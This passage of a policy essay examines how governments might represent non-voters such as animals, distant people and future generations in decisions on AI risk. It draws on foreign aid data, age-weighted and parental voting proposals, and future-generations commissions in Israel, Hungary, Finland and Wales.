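Whether human survival is good for farm animals depends on whether their lives are worth living. If a hen's life in a crowded shed contains more suffering than pleasure, human survival means that billions more hens will suffer. But it also keeps open the chance that people will treat animals better, or help wild animals that suffer from hunger and disease. An AI disaster that killed every human might well kill the animals too. A trustee for animals could therefore reasonably be unsure whether to support a larger budget for preventing human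 extinction.

Counting a neglected group's interests can therefore lower the best level of spending, because some groups might not want more safety. In the worked example, the weights on the benefits of safety added up to 210, so the best level was 210 units. If animals would lose from human survival and had a weight of −30, the best level would be 180. Voters acting only for themselves would buy 60 units, so there would be a shortfall in either case.

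Few people will think the suffering of hens is a reason to care less about human extinction. They can take it as a reason to improve farms instead. Still, the possibility that it is a reason to care less about extinction makes the treatment of animals a poor guide to spending on AI safety, since people who neglect animals and people who neglect AI safety may not be neglecting the same good.

### Foreign aid

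Foreign aid is the clearest record of what elected governments do for distant people. In 2025 it fell from 0.34% of donor countries' combined income to 0.26%, according to the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations' target of 0.7%.

Foreign aid fell by 23.1% in 2025 after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, the largest fall on record. OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) attributes three-quarters of the fall to the United States, which cut its aid by 56.9% in one year. It is hard to imagine Congress cutting American pensions by that much, because pensioners would vote against anyone who tried. Patients who lose a malaria clinic in Mozambique can't vote in American elections. This is probably the best evidence from any of the three groups that lacking a vote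 makes people easier to neglect.

The cut in aid has other possible explanations. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) mentions pressure on budgets, rising defence spending and a wish to put domestic priorities first. Voters may also doubt that aid works, as they doubt that long-term policies will bring the promised benefits. And aid rose by nearly a third in the four years from 2019, though distant people had no vote then either. Their lack of a vote makes aid easier to cut, but it doesn't explain why the cut came in 2025.

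Aid also goes disproportionately to places whose safety matters to the donors. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, counting money from the European Union's institutions, and $20.4 billion of that was loans. Sub-Saharan Africa, which has more than thirty times as many people, received $29.2 billion. Donors spent another $23 billion of aid on refugees in their own countries.

Yet governments have also cut aid that would protect their own citizens. In June 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda both had outbreaks of Ebola, which travellers can carry to other countries. The OECD projected that between 2024 and 2026 health aid would fall by 47% for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 54% for Uganda. Voters in donor countries had a selfish reason to oppose these cuts, just as they had one to want better levees.

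Aid also gives a rough idea of how much voters care about strangers. Suppose an extra dollar is worth 50 times as much to someone who lives on $1,000 a year as to someone who lives on $50,000. A voter with $50,000 who refuses to give one more dollar acts as if the poorer person's wellbeing counts for less than a fiftieth of their own. If half the money would never reach the poorer person, the threshold is a twenty-fifth. In the earlier example, voters gave everyone else's benefits a weight of a fifth, which raised spending on safety from 60 units to 90. A weight of a fiftieth would raise it only to 63.

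### Seats for people who can speak

Distant people can say what they want, so nobody needs to guess for them. A Kenyan minister can state Kenya's position on a proposed AI treaty, and Kenyan voters can remove her if she gets it wrong. Giving Kenya a trustee chosen in Washington would be unnecessary and insulting. Kenya needs a seat where governments make the decisions, and enough technical staff to use it well. Representation by government works less well for people under dictatorships, whose ministers may speak only for the ruling family.

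Distant people also have some power. They can tax foreign companies, sell their minerals to someone else or refuse to sign a treaty. A government that mistreats them may need their help in ten years. Animals and future people have nothing to offer or withhold.

People in poorer countries share the risk of an AI catastrophe but may get fewer of the benefits, or get them later. This affects how long they should want to wait. In Bostrom's example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the average person should want to launch superintelligence after 9.4 years. Someone with only 30 years left, but the same prospect of a very long life, should want to launch after about 7 years. If the new medicine took 20 years to reach their country, the best launch date for them would change very little, since surviving until it arrived could still bring more than a thousand extra years.

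But if the best treatments never arrive and AI adds only five years to that person's life, the best choice under the same formula is to wait about 25 years, because the launch would bring nearly all the danger and little of the reward. Poor countries could therefore want faster or slower development than rich ones, depending largely on whether they expect to share the gains. Claims that the world's poor want AI quickly, or want it to stop, should be based on asking them what they expect to receive.

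### Where the comparison fails

Krznaric's colonial metaphor works for nuclear waste, because present people get the electricity and later people get the waste. It works badly for extinction, because an imperial government could ruin a colony and stay safe at home, but if a government let AI kill everyone, its own voters would die too.

AI safety differs from farm reform and foreign aid in that selfish voters would pay for some of it to protect themselves. They would pay nothing for the comfort of hens, so predicting their spending on AI safety from the way they treat hens would give far too low an estimate.

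Budgets also fit the comparison badly. Even after the cuts, the United States gave $29 billion in foreign aid in 2025, about 2,900 times the $10 million it spends on CAISI, the government body that tests advanced AI. If missing votes were the main influence on budgets, one would expect Americans to spend more on protecting themselves than on helping foreigners. The two budgets are not perfectly comparable, because aid has had decades to grow and gives the country influence abroad. But the gap suggests that something other than missing votes keeps CAISI's budget small.

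Refuges are an exception. Most voters would never use one, so how they treat distant people may be a fairly good guide to how much they would spend on refuges.

### Where it holds better

Dividing the gains from AI is more like giving aid, because whatever one group receives, another has to give up. Suppose AI adds $10 trillion a year to the income of donor countries. If they keep giving 0.26% of it, another $26 billion a year will go abroad, or $26 each for a billion of the world's poorest people. Greater wealth might not make donors more generous. In 2025 their economies grew by 1.7%, but their aid fell by almost a quarter.

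Cheap technology could do more than generosity for both distant people and animals. A program that helps a nurse in Malawi diagnose malaria may cost very little to copy once it exists. If AI helps to produce a meat substitute that tastes as good as lamb and costs less, Denver's voters may no longer care whether the slaughterhouse stays open. Helping animals would then no longer conflict with what voters want to eat, which seems to have limited what they would do for animals so far.

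The comparison also holds fairly well for lock-in. If American politicians in 1900 had been able to permanently fix who could vote, most women would never have gained the vote, and most of the men who made the decision would have lost nothing they cared about. Permanent rules written today would likewise preserve today's treatment of animals and people abroad. Present voters' wish to survive gives them no reason to prevent this, so preventing it depends entirely on their concern for others. Rules that expire would at least allow later voters to treat these groups better.

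A similar problem arises over whose values AI systems should follow. Seth Baum's *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020) examines the popular idea of building AI that acts on the combined views of society. It argues that society has no single combined view for an AI system to find. Designers first have to decide whose views to include, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them, which Baum calls standing, measurement and aggregation. They can't leave these decisions to the AI system, because it needs some answer to each before it can begin.

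Suppose a company wants its AI system to advise farmers in line with public opinion, and it surveys 1,000 American adults. Hens, Malawians and people born in 2150 have no say in that survey, so their interests count only as much as the respondents care about them. The same is true of non-voters in elections, so evidence from aid and ballot measures is relevant. But a company can change whom it includes without a new electoral law.

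Some researchers want AI developers to take animals into account. In *AI ethics: the case for including animals* (2022), Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse point out that people who write about AI ethics rarely mention animals, although AI already affects them on farms and elsewhere. In *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (2025), Kanepajs and colleagues asked chatbots thousands of questions about how to treat animals and scored whether the answers would make harm more or less likely. Scores differed significantly between leading models and between kinds of animal. Such tests can compare models, but someone still has to decide what counts as harm to a given animal, such as a fish.

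Giving every group standing would not make it easier to decide how to learn what each group wants or how to combine those wants. Designers can survey Malawians and observe hens, but they can only guess what people in 2150 will want. If they count 10,000 future people for each person alive, those guesses will make up 99.99% of the total, and whoever makes them will largely determine the result.

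## Ways to represent people who cannot vote

Nobody can ask people in 2150 what they want, so every method of representing them relies on somebody alive today. Some reformers would give extra votes to people who seem to have more reason to think ahead, such as parents and the young. Others would keep one vote per person but reward decision-makers for results that appear decades later, or appoint a trustee to represent future people.

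### Extra votes for parents

Parents could vote on behalf of their young children, so that a mother of two would cast three votes. People often call this Demeny voting, after the demographer Paul Demeny, who suggested it in the 1980s. *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice* (Van Parijs, 1998) traces the idea to the French writer Henri Lasserre, who proposed in 1873 that every citizen should have a vote from birth, with fathers casting the votes of their wives and children.

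In 1923 the French National Assembly agreed by 440 votes to 135 to consider extra votes for parents together with votes for women. The government delayed, a financial crisis followed, and neither proposal went further. Extra votes for parents have almost no track record. Van Parijs knows of their use only in French-ruled Tunisia and Morocco between the world wars, where fathers of four or more children had a second vote.

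Supporters disagree about which parent should cast a child's vote. The sociologist Stein Ringen would give it to mothers, because his research on family budgets suggested that they put children's interests first more reliably than fathers do. Others would split the votes evenly between parents. Divorced parents might argue over their children's votes.

Children made up about 26% of the American population in 2000, so giving each of them a vote would have increased the electorate by about a third. If adults were evenly divided over a long-term policy, but parents cast 60% of their children's votes for it, support would rise from 50% to about 53%.

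It is unclear whether parents would vote differently on their children's behalf. John's *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* describes a Japanese survey that asked parents to do this. A sizeable minority chose a different party from their usual one. This suggests that some parents would take the task seriously, though the party they chose for their children may not have cared more about the future.

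Extra votes for parents would do more for children than for future people. A five-year-old may live past 2100, and her father has a reason to oppose an AI policy that suits only people over 60. Neither has a similar stake in what happens in 2200. The argument that these votes would also help later generations depends, as Van Parijs says, on a guess that adults who live with children look further ahead than other adults.

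### Heavier votes for the young

In *Age-Weighted Voting*, MacAskill (2019) suggests making younger people's votes count for more, very roughly in proportion to the years they have left. The votes of people aged 18 to 27 would have a weight of 6, and the weight would fall by 1 every ten years until it reached 1 at age 68. In the United States, this would lower the age of the median voter from 55 to 40. MacAskill thinks the idea deserves more investigation but does not endorse it yet.

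Everyone would have the same voting power at the same age, so nobody who lived a full life under the system would lose by it. It would also be fairer to people who die young. Under equal voting, someone who dies at 38 has been able to vote for 20 years, 29% of the 70 years that someone who lives to 88 gets. Under MacAskill's weights, the person who dies at 38 would have had 50% of the longer-lived person's lifetime voting power.

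The change would be harder on people who are already old, because their votes had ordinary weight when they were young and would count for less now. MacAskill suggests phasing the weights in, or passing the law now and having it take effect in twenty years.

It also matters that votes are weighted by age instead of life expectancy. Van Parijs considers giving a third vote to anyone who can expect to live at least 50 more years. In the United States in the 1990s, white men met that condition until they were 24, but black men stopped meeting it at 16, before they were old enough to vote, so they would never have had the third vote.

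Even large weights may change few decisions. Suppose that 100 people vote on a long-term policy that is more popular among the young.

| Age group | Voters | Support | Weight of each vote | Weighted votes | Weighted votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 30 | 60% | 6 | 180 | 108 |
| Middle | 40 | 50% | 4 | 160 | 80 |
| Old | 30 | 40% | 1 | 30 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 50% | | 370 | 200 |

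Support is 50% with equal votes and 54% (200 out of 370) with the weights. If support is the same at every age, the weights make no difference.

John finds no stable link between age and support for long-term policy. He lists studies from psychology and economics that tested whether older people are less willing to wait for a larger reward. Five found that they are, six found the opposite and three found no relationship. Many tested delays of less than a year, so they are weak evidence about policies that take decades. A pension experiment by Jacobs and Matthews, which is much closer to politics, found no clear effect of age on people's willingness to pay now for a later benefit.

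The best evidence on the other side comes from 305 Swiss referendums, in which a 20-year-old was about 10% more likely than an 80-year-old to vote for the environment. If support in the table ran from 55% among the young to 45% among the old, the weights would raise total support from 50% to 52%.

Giving more weight to young people's votes could decide a close vote. In 1990 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to give up nuclear power, with 47% in favour overall but 64% among those under 30. Extra weight for the young might have changed the result. But a country that closes its nuclear plants may burn more gas, so it isn't obvious that people born in 2150 would have wanted the proposal to pass.

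The pace of AI may divide the generations more sharply than pensions or the environment do. In the earlier example based on Bostrom's model, the risk from superintelligence started at 50% and fell by 10% a year. If people expect to live to 80 and care only about themselves, the best delay under the same formula is about six years for a 55-year-old and more than nine for a 40-year-old. Lowering the median voter's age from 55 to 40 could lengthen the wait by half, but the wait would still be far shorter than the 38 years that would be best for humanity as a whole.

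Young voters also have short-term interests. A commenter on MacAskill's post predicts that politicians would compete for their heavier votes by promising to cancel student debt. Van Parijs mentions a narrower reform, in which laws of special long-term importance would need a majority among younger voters' representatives as well as an overall majority. Those representatives could then block a sensible law to slow AI down as well as a reckless one to speed it up.

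### Rewards that arrive thirty years later

John proposes a permanent assembly of randomly chosen voters under 40, who would hear from experts and advise the legislature on behalf of future generations. The proposal relies on young people having longer left to live, and doesn't assume that they are wiser or more generous than their parents. Citizens' assemblies already do similar work, and Ireland's led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion.

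The new part is how members would be paid. Thirty years after they served, another assembly would judge how their advice had turned out and decide how large a pension bonus they deserved. John wants young members because someone who served at 30 would collect at 60, while a 70-year-old would have to live to 100.

The later assembly would face the same test thirty years after that. Members in 2026 would therefore try to please the assembly of 2056, which would be trying to please the assembly of 2086. In theory this extends the incentive indefinitely, but the assembly of 2056 might simply reward people whose politics it shared. If each assembly had an 80% chance of judging by the standards of the next one, the incentive would have about a 41% chance of reaching 2146.

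John's assembly could not block laws, but the legislature would have to read its advice and respond. The assembly would be public and prestigious enough that politicians would lose votes by ignoring it. Nobody has yet tried paying an assembly in this way, and John calls for experiments on how such rewards affect people's decisions.

John's assembly works worst against extinction. If AI kills everyone in 2040, there will be no assembly in 2056 to withhold the bonus. If humanity survives, members who recommended accepting a 10% risk of extinction may look as wise as those who recommended accepting none, and members who recommended expensive safety tests may look wasteful. The assembly is better suited to harms that people survive and later regret, such as a badly written AI law that proves hard to repeal.

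### Betting on what later voters will think

In a comment on MacAskill's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested a cheaper way to let later judgements influence today's politics. Each year a survey would ask the public about decisions made 10, 20 and 30 years earlier, for example whether the country had done too much or too little about climate change. People today could bet on what later surveys would find.

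These bets would take place in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if something happens. Suppose a contract pays £1 if the public of 2046 says that the government of 2026 did too little about AI safety. If it sells for 70p, traders on the whole think this is about 70% likely. An opposition politician could quote the price in a debate. Christiano thought a donor could pay for the surveys and subsidise the markets for a few million dollars, without any change to electoral law.

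One commenter replied that people might answer the survey dishonestly to move the markets on current policy. Someone who wants lower taxes in 2046 has a reason to say that taxes were too high in 2026, even if they don't think so. Christiano answered that this matters less on broad questions, because people who want more of something now usually also think there was too little of it before. Another commenter doubted that most people would judge an old policy carefully, but also saw problems with asking only experts.

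A long wait also distorts the price. At an interest rate of 3%, a certain payment of £1 in twenty years is worth 55p today, so traders would pay less than 55p even for a near certainty. To correct this, the market would have to pay interest on the money it held.

A more serious distortion is that the survey leaves out anyone the policy kills, and these people would have objected most strongly. Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of making everyone rich. Almost everyone who answers the survey in 2046 will be rich and may approve of the policy, so the market will predict approval.

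### Trustees in Israel and Hungary

Several countries have appointed trustees for future generations. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. A special parliamentary committee chose the commission's head, Shlomo Shoham, who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee. The World Future Council's *Knesset Paper* (2016) lists the environment, natural resources and science among the fields in his remit and reports that he could initiate bills.

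The commission could also delay other people's bills. The NCSDs directory entry *National Commission for Future Generations* reports the World Future Council's view that this gave it an informal veto. The power to delay can give a body considerable influence in a parliament, because a minister with a budget deadline may well change a clause to avoid losing a month.

The Knesset shut the commission down after about five years. *Institutions for a Sustainable Future* (2021) dates the commission's work from 2001 to 2006. According to FDSD, members disliked its cost and felt it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One complained that it failed to separate giving facts from deciding what was morally good, "depriving us of our role". This complaint has some merit, because how much present people should give up for later ones is a moral question, and Israelis had elected the Knesset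 to answer such questions.

Hungary had an ombudsman for future generations with similarly strong powers. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two bodies' powers included delaying decisions and taking legal action. Hungary abolished the separate office in 2011 after critics came to see it as intrusive. Since 2012 a deputy commissioner within the national human rights institution has done the job.

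### Weaker bodies in Finland and Wales

Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members, all ordinary members of parliament, study long-term questions, including the effects of new technology, and prepare parliament's reply to a report on the future that the government submits once each term. The committee seldom handles bills, so it rarely threatens anyone's interests. Because its members are elected like their colleagues, nobody can accuse it of interfering with parliament from outside, but they also face the same pressure to please present voters.

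Wales went further with its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which sets seven long-term goals and places duties on the Welsh government, local councils and other public bodies. A commissioner can review how a body is meeting its duties and make recommendations. The body must publish a response that explains any refusal to follow them. The Auditor General for Wales must also examine how public bodies apply the Act.

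The commissioner cannot veto a decision or take a public body to court. Averchenkova and colleagues report that the first commissioner used the formal power of review only twice, and that her budget peaked at £1.8 million, or about 60p per person in Wales.

Her best-known success came in 2019, when the government dropped a plan to spend £1.4 billion on a motorway around Newport. The commissioner had argued that the road was bad for the environment and for public finances, and would do nothing for the quarter of Welsh families without a car. The first minister said the Act had been instrumental in the decision. But the road was expensive and had other opponents, so it is hard to tell whether the government would have built it without her involvement. One person Averchenkova and colleagues interviewed thought her work took at least eight years to have a measurable effect.

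Some of the commissioner's work was much less visible. She looked for officials who already wanted to plan further ahead and gave them a law they could quote to their superiors. One manager used it to justify buying recycled furniture for a new office, along with carpets from a firm that spends its profits on carpeting poorer families' homes. This was a welcome result, but a far smaller one than preventing a catastrophe.

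Of the four bodies, the two with strong powers lost them and the two with weak powers have lasted. John cites Jones and colleagues for the view that governments repeal such bodies mainly because they have too much formal power. Four cases are too few to establish this, and many central banks and constitutional courts have survived for decades with far more power. In interviews by Averchenkova and colleagues, the protection against abolition mentioned most often was support from several parties, which central banks usually have.

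Weak bodies also tend to be involved at the wrong stages of policymaking. A review cited by Averchenkova and colleagues found that most trustees for future generations help choose which problems a government considers and later comment on the results, but few take part while officials write and adopt the policy. Averchenkova and colleagues suggest a compromise taken from climate councils, in which governments must consider a trustee's advice at critical stages and explain publicly if they reject it.

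Suppose a minister wants to halve the budget of the agency that tests AI systems. A trustee for future generations could not prevent the cut, but could require the minister to explain before the vote why people born in 2050 would be just as safe. Journalists and opponents could then use a poor explanation against her.

### Asking people to speak for the future

Researchers in Japan have tried a simpler method, called Future Design, in which they ask some participants in a discussion to imagine that they live in the future and to argue for the people of that time. The Institute of Development Studies describes one study in which 60% of participants chose an environment-friendly option when some students represented future generations, compared with 28% when none did.

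An urban planning workshop gave similar results. The group with imaginary future residents focused on redesigning the whole transport system. Groups that considered only their own perspective wanted better crèches and shorter waits to see a doctor.

These results suggest that people may ignore the future simply because they aren't thinking about it. That would make Future Design an easy remedy, since a parliamentary committee could give two of its members the same task for an afternoon. But participants who hear somebody speak for the future can also guess which choice the researchers hope to see. They also give up little by agreeing in a workshop, whereas a real council would have to raise taxes to act on the same choice. The workshop's choices also show that helping the future isn't always the same as helping non-voters, since crèches are for children, who cannot vote either and will be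 alive for most of this century.

The method probably works better for transport than for AI. A person who imagines living in 2060 can be fairly sure they would want reliable trains. They would find it much harder to judge whether they would be grateful for a ten-year pause in AI development, because that depends on how dangerous the systems would have been.

### Who may speak for people who cannot object?

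The political theorist Michael Saward treats representation as a claim that the people concerned can accept or reject. When a union leader claims to speak for nurses, for example, the nurses can say that she doesn't. Byskov and Hyams, in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, agree with him about ordinary cases, but not about future people, who cannot accept or reject such a claim.

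Byskov and Hyams therefore propose a "hypothetical acceptance" criterion. A representative of future people is legitimate if she is willing and able to represent their interests in a way we can reasonably expect they would approve of if they could. They compare this to medical consent. If a patient is unconscious, doctors may ask his sister to decide, and she should choose what he would have chosen, even if she would want something different for herself.

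Anyone could claim that future generations would approve of them, so Byskov and Hyams add two practical tests. The representative should have lived through something similar to what future people will face, and should be motivated to help them. The tests are connected, because psychologists have found that shared experience often produces empathy and that empathy makes people more willing to help. Requiring experience also makes it harder for ambitious people to fake concern, since it is easier to check whether someone's house has flooded than whether she sincerely cares about people living in 2150.

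Byskov and Hyams conclude that the best representatives for climate policy are people whom climate change has already harmed. One objection is that a family whose house has flooded may want compensation now, paid for with debt that later generations will have to repay. They reply that measures such as reducing poverty help present and future victims alike, and that empathy should discourage the family from passing on the cost. The first part of the reply is more convincing than the second, because a family can feel empathy for later flood victims and still need money now to repair its house.

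Another objection is that such representatives would favour future people over present ones. Byskov and Hyams answer that the representatives should do so, just as a lawyer favours her client, and that the balance between generations should come from how much power each side's representatives have.

Byskov and Hyams write only about climate, and their tests are harder to apply to AI. People who have lived under a dictatorship know something about life under a permanent AI-run one, so they might represent future people well on the risk of lock-in. People who have lost jobs to AI could speak for later workers. But nobody has experienced human extinction, and the people it would prevent from ever existing could not approve of a representative, even hypothetically, unless they first existed.

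The comparison with medical consent is also imperfect because the sister knows her brother, while a trustee for 2150 doesn't know which people will be born. The trustee's advice may affect who is born, and those people might approve of it for that reason alone. Byskov and Hyams set this non-identity problem aside.

Hypothetical approval may not add much. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that saying people would have agreed to something is usually a roundabout way of saying that it is fair. If he is right, the trustee's task is to weigh future people's interests fairly, and critics can judge her arguments without guessing what people in 2150 would say. That would make a trustee who publishes her reasons easier to defend than one with a veto.

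### Does lasting protection have to be permanent?

A trustee whom the next parliament can dismiss may not protect anyone for long. Gregory and Maheshwari argue that institutions seriously designed for the very long term would need features that democracy cannot accept:

- Voters could not abolish them.
- Later governments could not reverse their decisions.
- Experts would hold authority because of their knowledge, without having to win elections.
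- Public pressure could not affect their budgets or members.
- Future people's interests would prevail over those of present people.

Democracy, by contrast, requires officials to seek a new mandate regularly and lets each majority undo what the last one did. Gregory and Maheshwari compare institutional reform to replacing the parts of a car. A car with a new engine is still a car, but after enough replacements it becomes something else. A country with all five features might still hold elections, but its voters would no longer control its future.

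One of Gregory and Maheshwari's examples is a constitutional requirement for a 90% majority to change the country's AI safety rules. In a parliament of 100 members, 11 could keep a rule that the other 89 believed was doing harm. This is very close to lock-in, one of the things that future people most need protection from. Gregory and Maheshwari allow that humanity's survival might justify such a requirement, but they don't think anyone should call it democratic.

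Their argument is strongest against permanent rule by experts on behalf of trillions of people in the distant future. They do not object to ordinary long-term planning. A commenter on their essay points out that what they call requirements are only things that someone who cared only about the long term might want. An animal welfare campaigner might also like a law that 90% of voters could not repeal, but she still gains from one that a simple majority could repeal. The commenter adds that people who care about the long term have their own reason to leave decisions open, since later people will probably know more.

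How long protection must last also depends on how long the danger lasts. If each new parliament has a 10% chance of repealing an AI safety law, the law has a 73% chance of surviving three elections, or about twelve years. That could be enough if AI is most dangerous during a short transition, but it would be far too little for nuclear waste, which stays dangerous for thousands of years.

Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, doubts that any generation can leave the next one completely free. Whatever people build, burn or invent now will shape the choices of those who come later, so demanding full self-determination for them is contradictory. He recommends "reflective paternalism", which means accepting that we will influence later people and thinking carefully about how. On this view, a country that refuses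 to pass any lasting rules about AI does not leave the decision to future generations, because whichever company moves fastest may make it first.

Thompson's idea that present people should be trustees of the democratic process gives a way to tell better entrenchment from worse. A rule that protects free elections, or stops a government from using AI to cancel them, binds later voters to keep them in charge, while a rule that fixes the values of every future AI system takes a decision away from them. Constitutions already contain rules that protect the democratic process, and most people don't think of those rules as undemocratic.

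### Would a public that cared need a trustee?

Baumann (2020), in *Representing future generations in the political process*, raises the more practical objection that a powerful trustee for future people seems to add little. Voters will create one only if they care enough about future people, and if they do, their ordinary representatives will already look after future people. Baumann later said that he did not hold this objection in a strong form.

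John replied that the argument would prove too much, since it would also imply that women did not need the vote once enough men were willing to grant it, or that a society willing to ban discrimination did not need the ban. He also argued that laws change attitudes, because people learn from them what their fellow citizens consider acceptable. A weak trustee might make concern for the future more normal, which could later make a stronger trustee possible. Some failures have little to do with how much people care. Ministers may never receive the right information, or may have nobody whose job is to think about 2060.

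A willing public might also want a trustee because its willingness may not last. An office that voters create after a frightening AI accident would still be writing reports after the accident had left the news. People commit themselves in a similar way when they set up automatic transfers to savings on payday.

The public may also care about such institutions without paying attention to them. Averchenkova and colleagues cite a survey in Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria, Sweden and the United States that found more than 75% support for them. Few politicians seem to win or lose elections over the subject, so a government can ignore that support for years. In 2023, after a citizens' petition, Spain's Balearic Islands passed a law to create a commission for future generations. The commission still did not exist when Averchenkova and colleagues wrote about it in 2026.

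But John's comparison with women's suffrage is limited, because women who had won the vote could punish any party that tried to take it away. Future people cannot defend their trustee, so she will always depend on the goodwill of the voters and politicians she is supposed to restrain.

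## Who speaks for non-voters in AI governance today

In November 2026 the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, Derek Walker, asked the Welsh Government to stop approving AI data centres until it had national guidance for them. AI companies need many of these buildings full of computers to train and run their systems. Walker's request is a rare example of an official trustee for future people trying to influence AI.

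### The Welsh call for a pause

Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* that Walker was worried about electricity, water, climate commitments and the people who live nearby. Walker wanted the government to assess the projects' combined effects, because a river that can supply one data centre may not be able to supply five. He also wanted local people to have an early say.

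Mansfield's *What does the data centre boom mean for Wales?* lists five proposed sites with a total capacity of more than 1.4 gigawatts, compared with about 154 megawatts operating in Wales in 2024. The UK government expects at least 5,000 jobs from its AI zone in south Wales, but that figure includes construction, and few people work in a data centre once it is running.

Walker's office commissioned a poll in which 66% of people in Wales were concerned about AI data centres' effect on natural resources such as water and energy. The poll doesn't show how many would support a pause, but it suggests that Walker was speaking for many present voters as well as for future people. That makes this case a weak test of whether a trustee can help people whom voters ignore.

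He also listened to some real non-voters. At a school in Caerleon he met Elin, a 14-year-old who wanted to know whether Newport would still have clean water and enough energy for its homes. People in Wales can vote for their parliament, the Senedd, at 16, so she will soon be able to put her question to a candidate as a voter.

Climate change is the part of Walker's case that matters most to people born after 2100, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Noise from cooling fans, by contrast, affects neighbours who can vote. But even the climate argument is uncertain, because a company that can't build in Wales might build in a country that burns more coal.

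Some people think Walker has misjudged what later generations want. A reader who commented on Price's article hoped to see their grandchildren working at the forefront of AI.

### Who could stop a data centre

Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, has no veto. The commissioner's *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) lists mostly powers to advise and encourage public bodies. A Senedd committee complained in *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (Senedd, 2026) that the Act lacks the power to hold those bodies to account.

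Welsh ministers do have the power to take planning decisions away from councils. They used it on 11 November, before Walker's call and a day before Cardiff's planning committee was due to consider a large data centre (Shipton, 2026, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*). They thought the project might conflict with national policy on transport, energy and flood risk. Opponents doubted that the council could judge the application fairly, because it owned the land and had agreed to sell it to the developer.

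The government did not agree to Walker's pause. It replied that it was preparing a planning policy for data centres, would publish an update by the end of the year, and already had environmental checks in place. Shipton reports in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* that on 2 December the government announced it was in talks with a private investor about another data centre, on a former opencast coal mine at Nant Helen. These talks do not amount to approval, but ministers would probably have waited if they had accepted Walker's argument.

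### Catastrophic risk is missing

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) concluded that the Welsh public sector was not ready for AI. It warned of discrimination, loss of privacy and the carbon emissions of data centres. Neither that finding nor the November call mentions the risk of lock-in or of an AI disaster that could kill many people. Knowledge Hub's *Cymru Can* (2024), which introduces the commissioner's strategy up to 2030, likewise presents AI as a matter of skills, public services and fairness.

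This is defensible. As Walker said in November, Wales can't determine the global direction of AI. But it does decide where to allow large buildings, so a small office may achieve more by asking about water than about superintelligence.

But Walker can address parts of the problem. Suppose a hospital in Swansea comes to rely on one AI system to schedule its operations. He could ask what the hospital would do if an attack disabled the system for a month or the supplier withdrew it. He could ask every public body the same question without new powers.

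In 2025 he asked the government for a commission on how AI would affect public services, jobs and digital infrastructure. In the Welsh Government's *Annex 1* (2026), ministers marked this recommendation "not applicable" because they already had an AI advisory group and had helped to write ethical guidelines for public bodies. Such guidelines don't cover whether a council should approve a private data centre, which the commission might have studied before the arguments in Cardiff began.

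### Europe's strategy for fairness between generations

The European Commission, which proposes laws for the European Union, adopted its *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* in March 2026. The strategy describes future generations as people who "cannot vote or speak for themselves", but most of its measures are for people already alive. The Commission will hold a youth week, publish a plan for longer, healthier lives, and continue to check how its main proposals affect young people. Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* summarized the aim as taking account of the needs of both young and older people.

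A 25-year-old who can't afford a flat in Dublin has a real complaint, but unlike someone who will be born in 2150, she can vote. Their interests may also conflict, for example if a government builds her a cheap flat with a loan that is still being repaid after the building is gone.

The strategy includes some measures that could help people not yet born. The Commission promises training in long-term planning for officials, an index of fairness between generations, and a progress report in early 2028. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations' *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) welcomes many of these, but points out that the EU's existing tools for looking ahead have had little influence. The Commission left out the independent two-chamber council that a citizens' panel had requested to protect fairness between generations. The Good Lobby's *Europe's first intergenerational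 fairness strategy falls short on action* (2026) also finds the plan short of concrete measures.

The Commission treats AI mainly as something people need access to and the skills to use. It has asked its ethics advisers for recommendations on AI, and it supports an AI tool meant to help officials think about the future. The strategy has no legal force. The EU's binding rules for AI are in the AI Act, which the strategy mentions only in a footnote.

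### Two United Nations agreements

In September 2024, UN members adopted two legally non-binding agreements at the same summit, the Declaration on Future Generations and the Global Digital Compact. The declaration is about people who don't yet exist, and it covers technology only in general terms. The compact covers AI directly, and much of it is about helping poorer countries share in the benefits.

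The compact led to two new bodies for AI, a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The declaration has no equivalent body. Price reports in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* that the UN has proposed a special envoy for future generations. An envoy could give evidence to the Global Dialogue, so that governments there would hear from at least one person whose job is to consider future generations.

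### Who sits on the bodies that deal with AI

The table covers the main international bodies, the British and American testing institutes (AISI and CAISI), the September 2026 agreement between the White House and AI companies, and two bodies that oversee developers from within.

| Body | Who sits | Who is absent | Whom its mandate names | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, at most two from any one country | Anyone appointed to speak for future people or animals | Humanity | Nothing |
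| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, with companies and other groups taking part | The same | Humanity | Nothing |
| AISI | British officials and researchers | Foreign governments, future people | "The UK and humanity" | Nothing by law |
| CAISI | American officials and researchers | Foreign governments, future people | Mainly American industry and national security | Nothing by law |
| White House accord | The president and six companies | Congress, foreign governments, the public | "The American people and the world" | Nothing by law |
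| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A few trustees with no financial stake in the company | Anyone whom the public elected | Humanity, over the long term | It can elect most of the company's directors |
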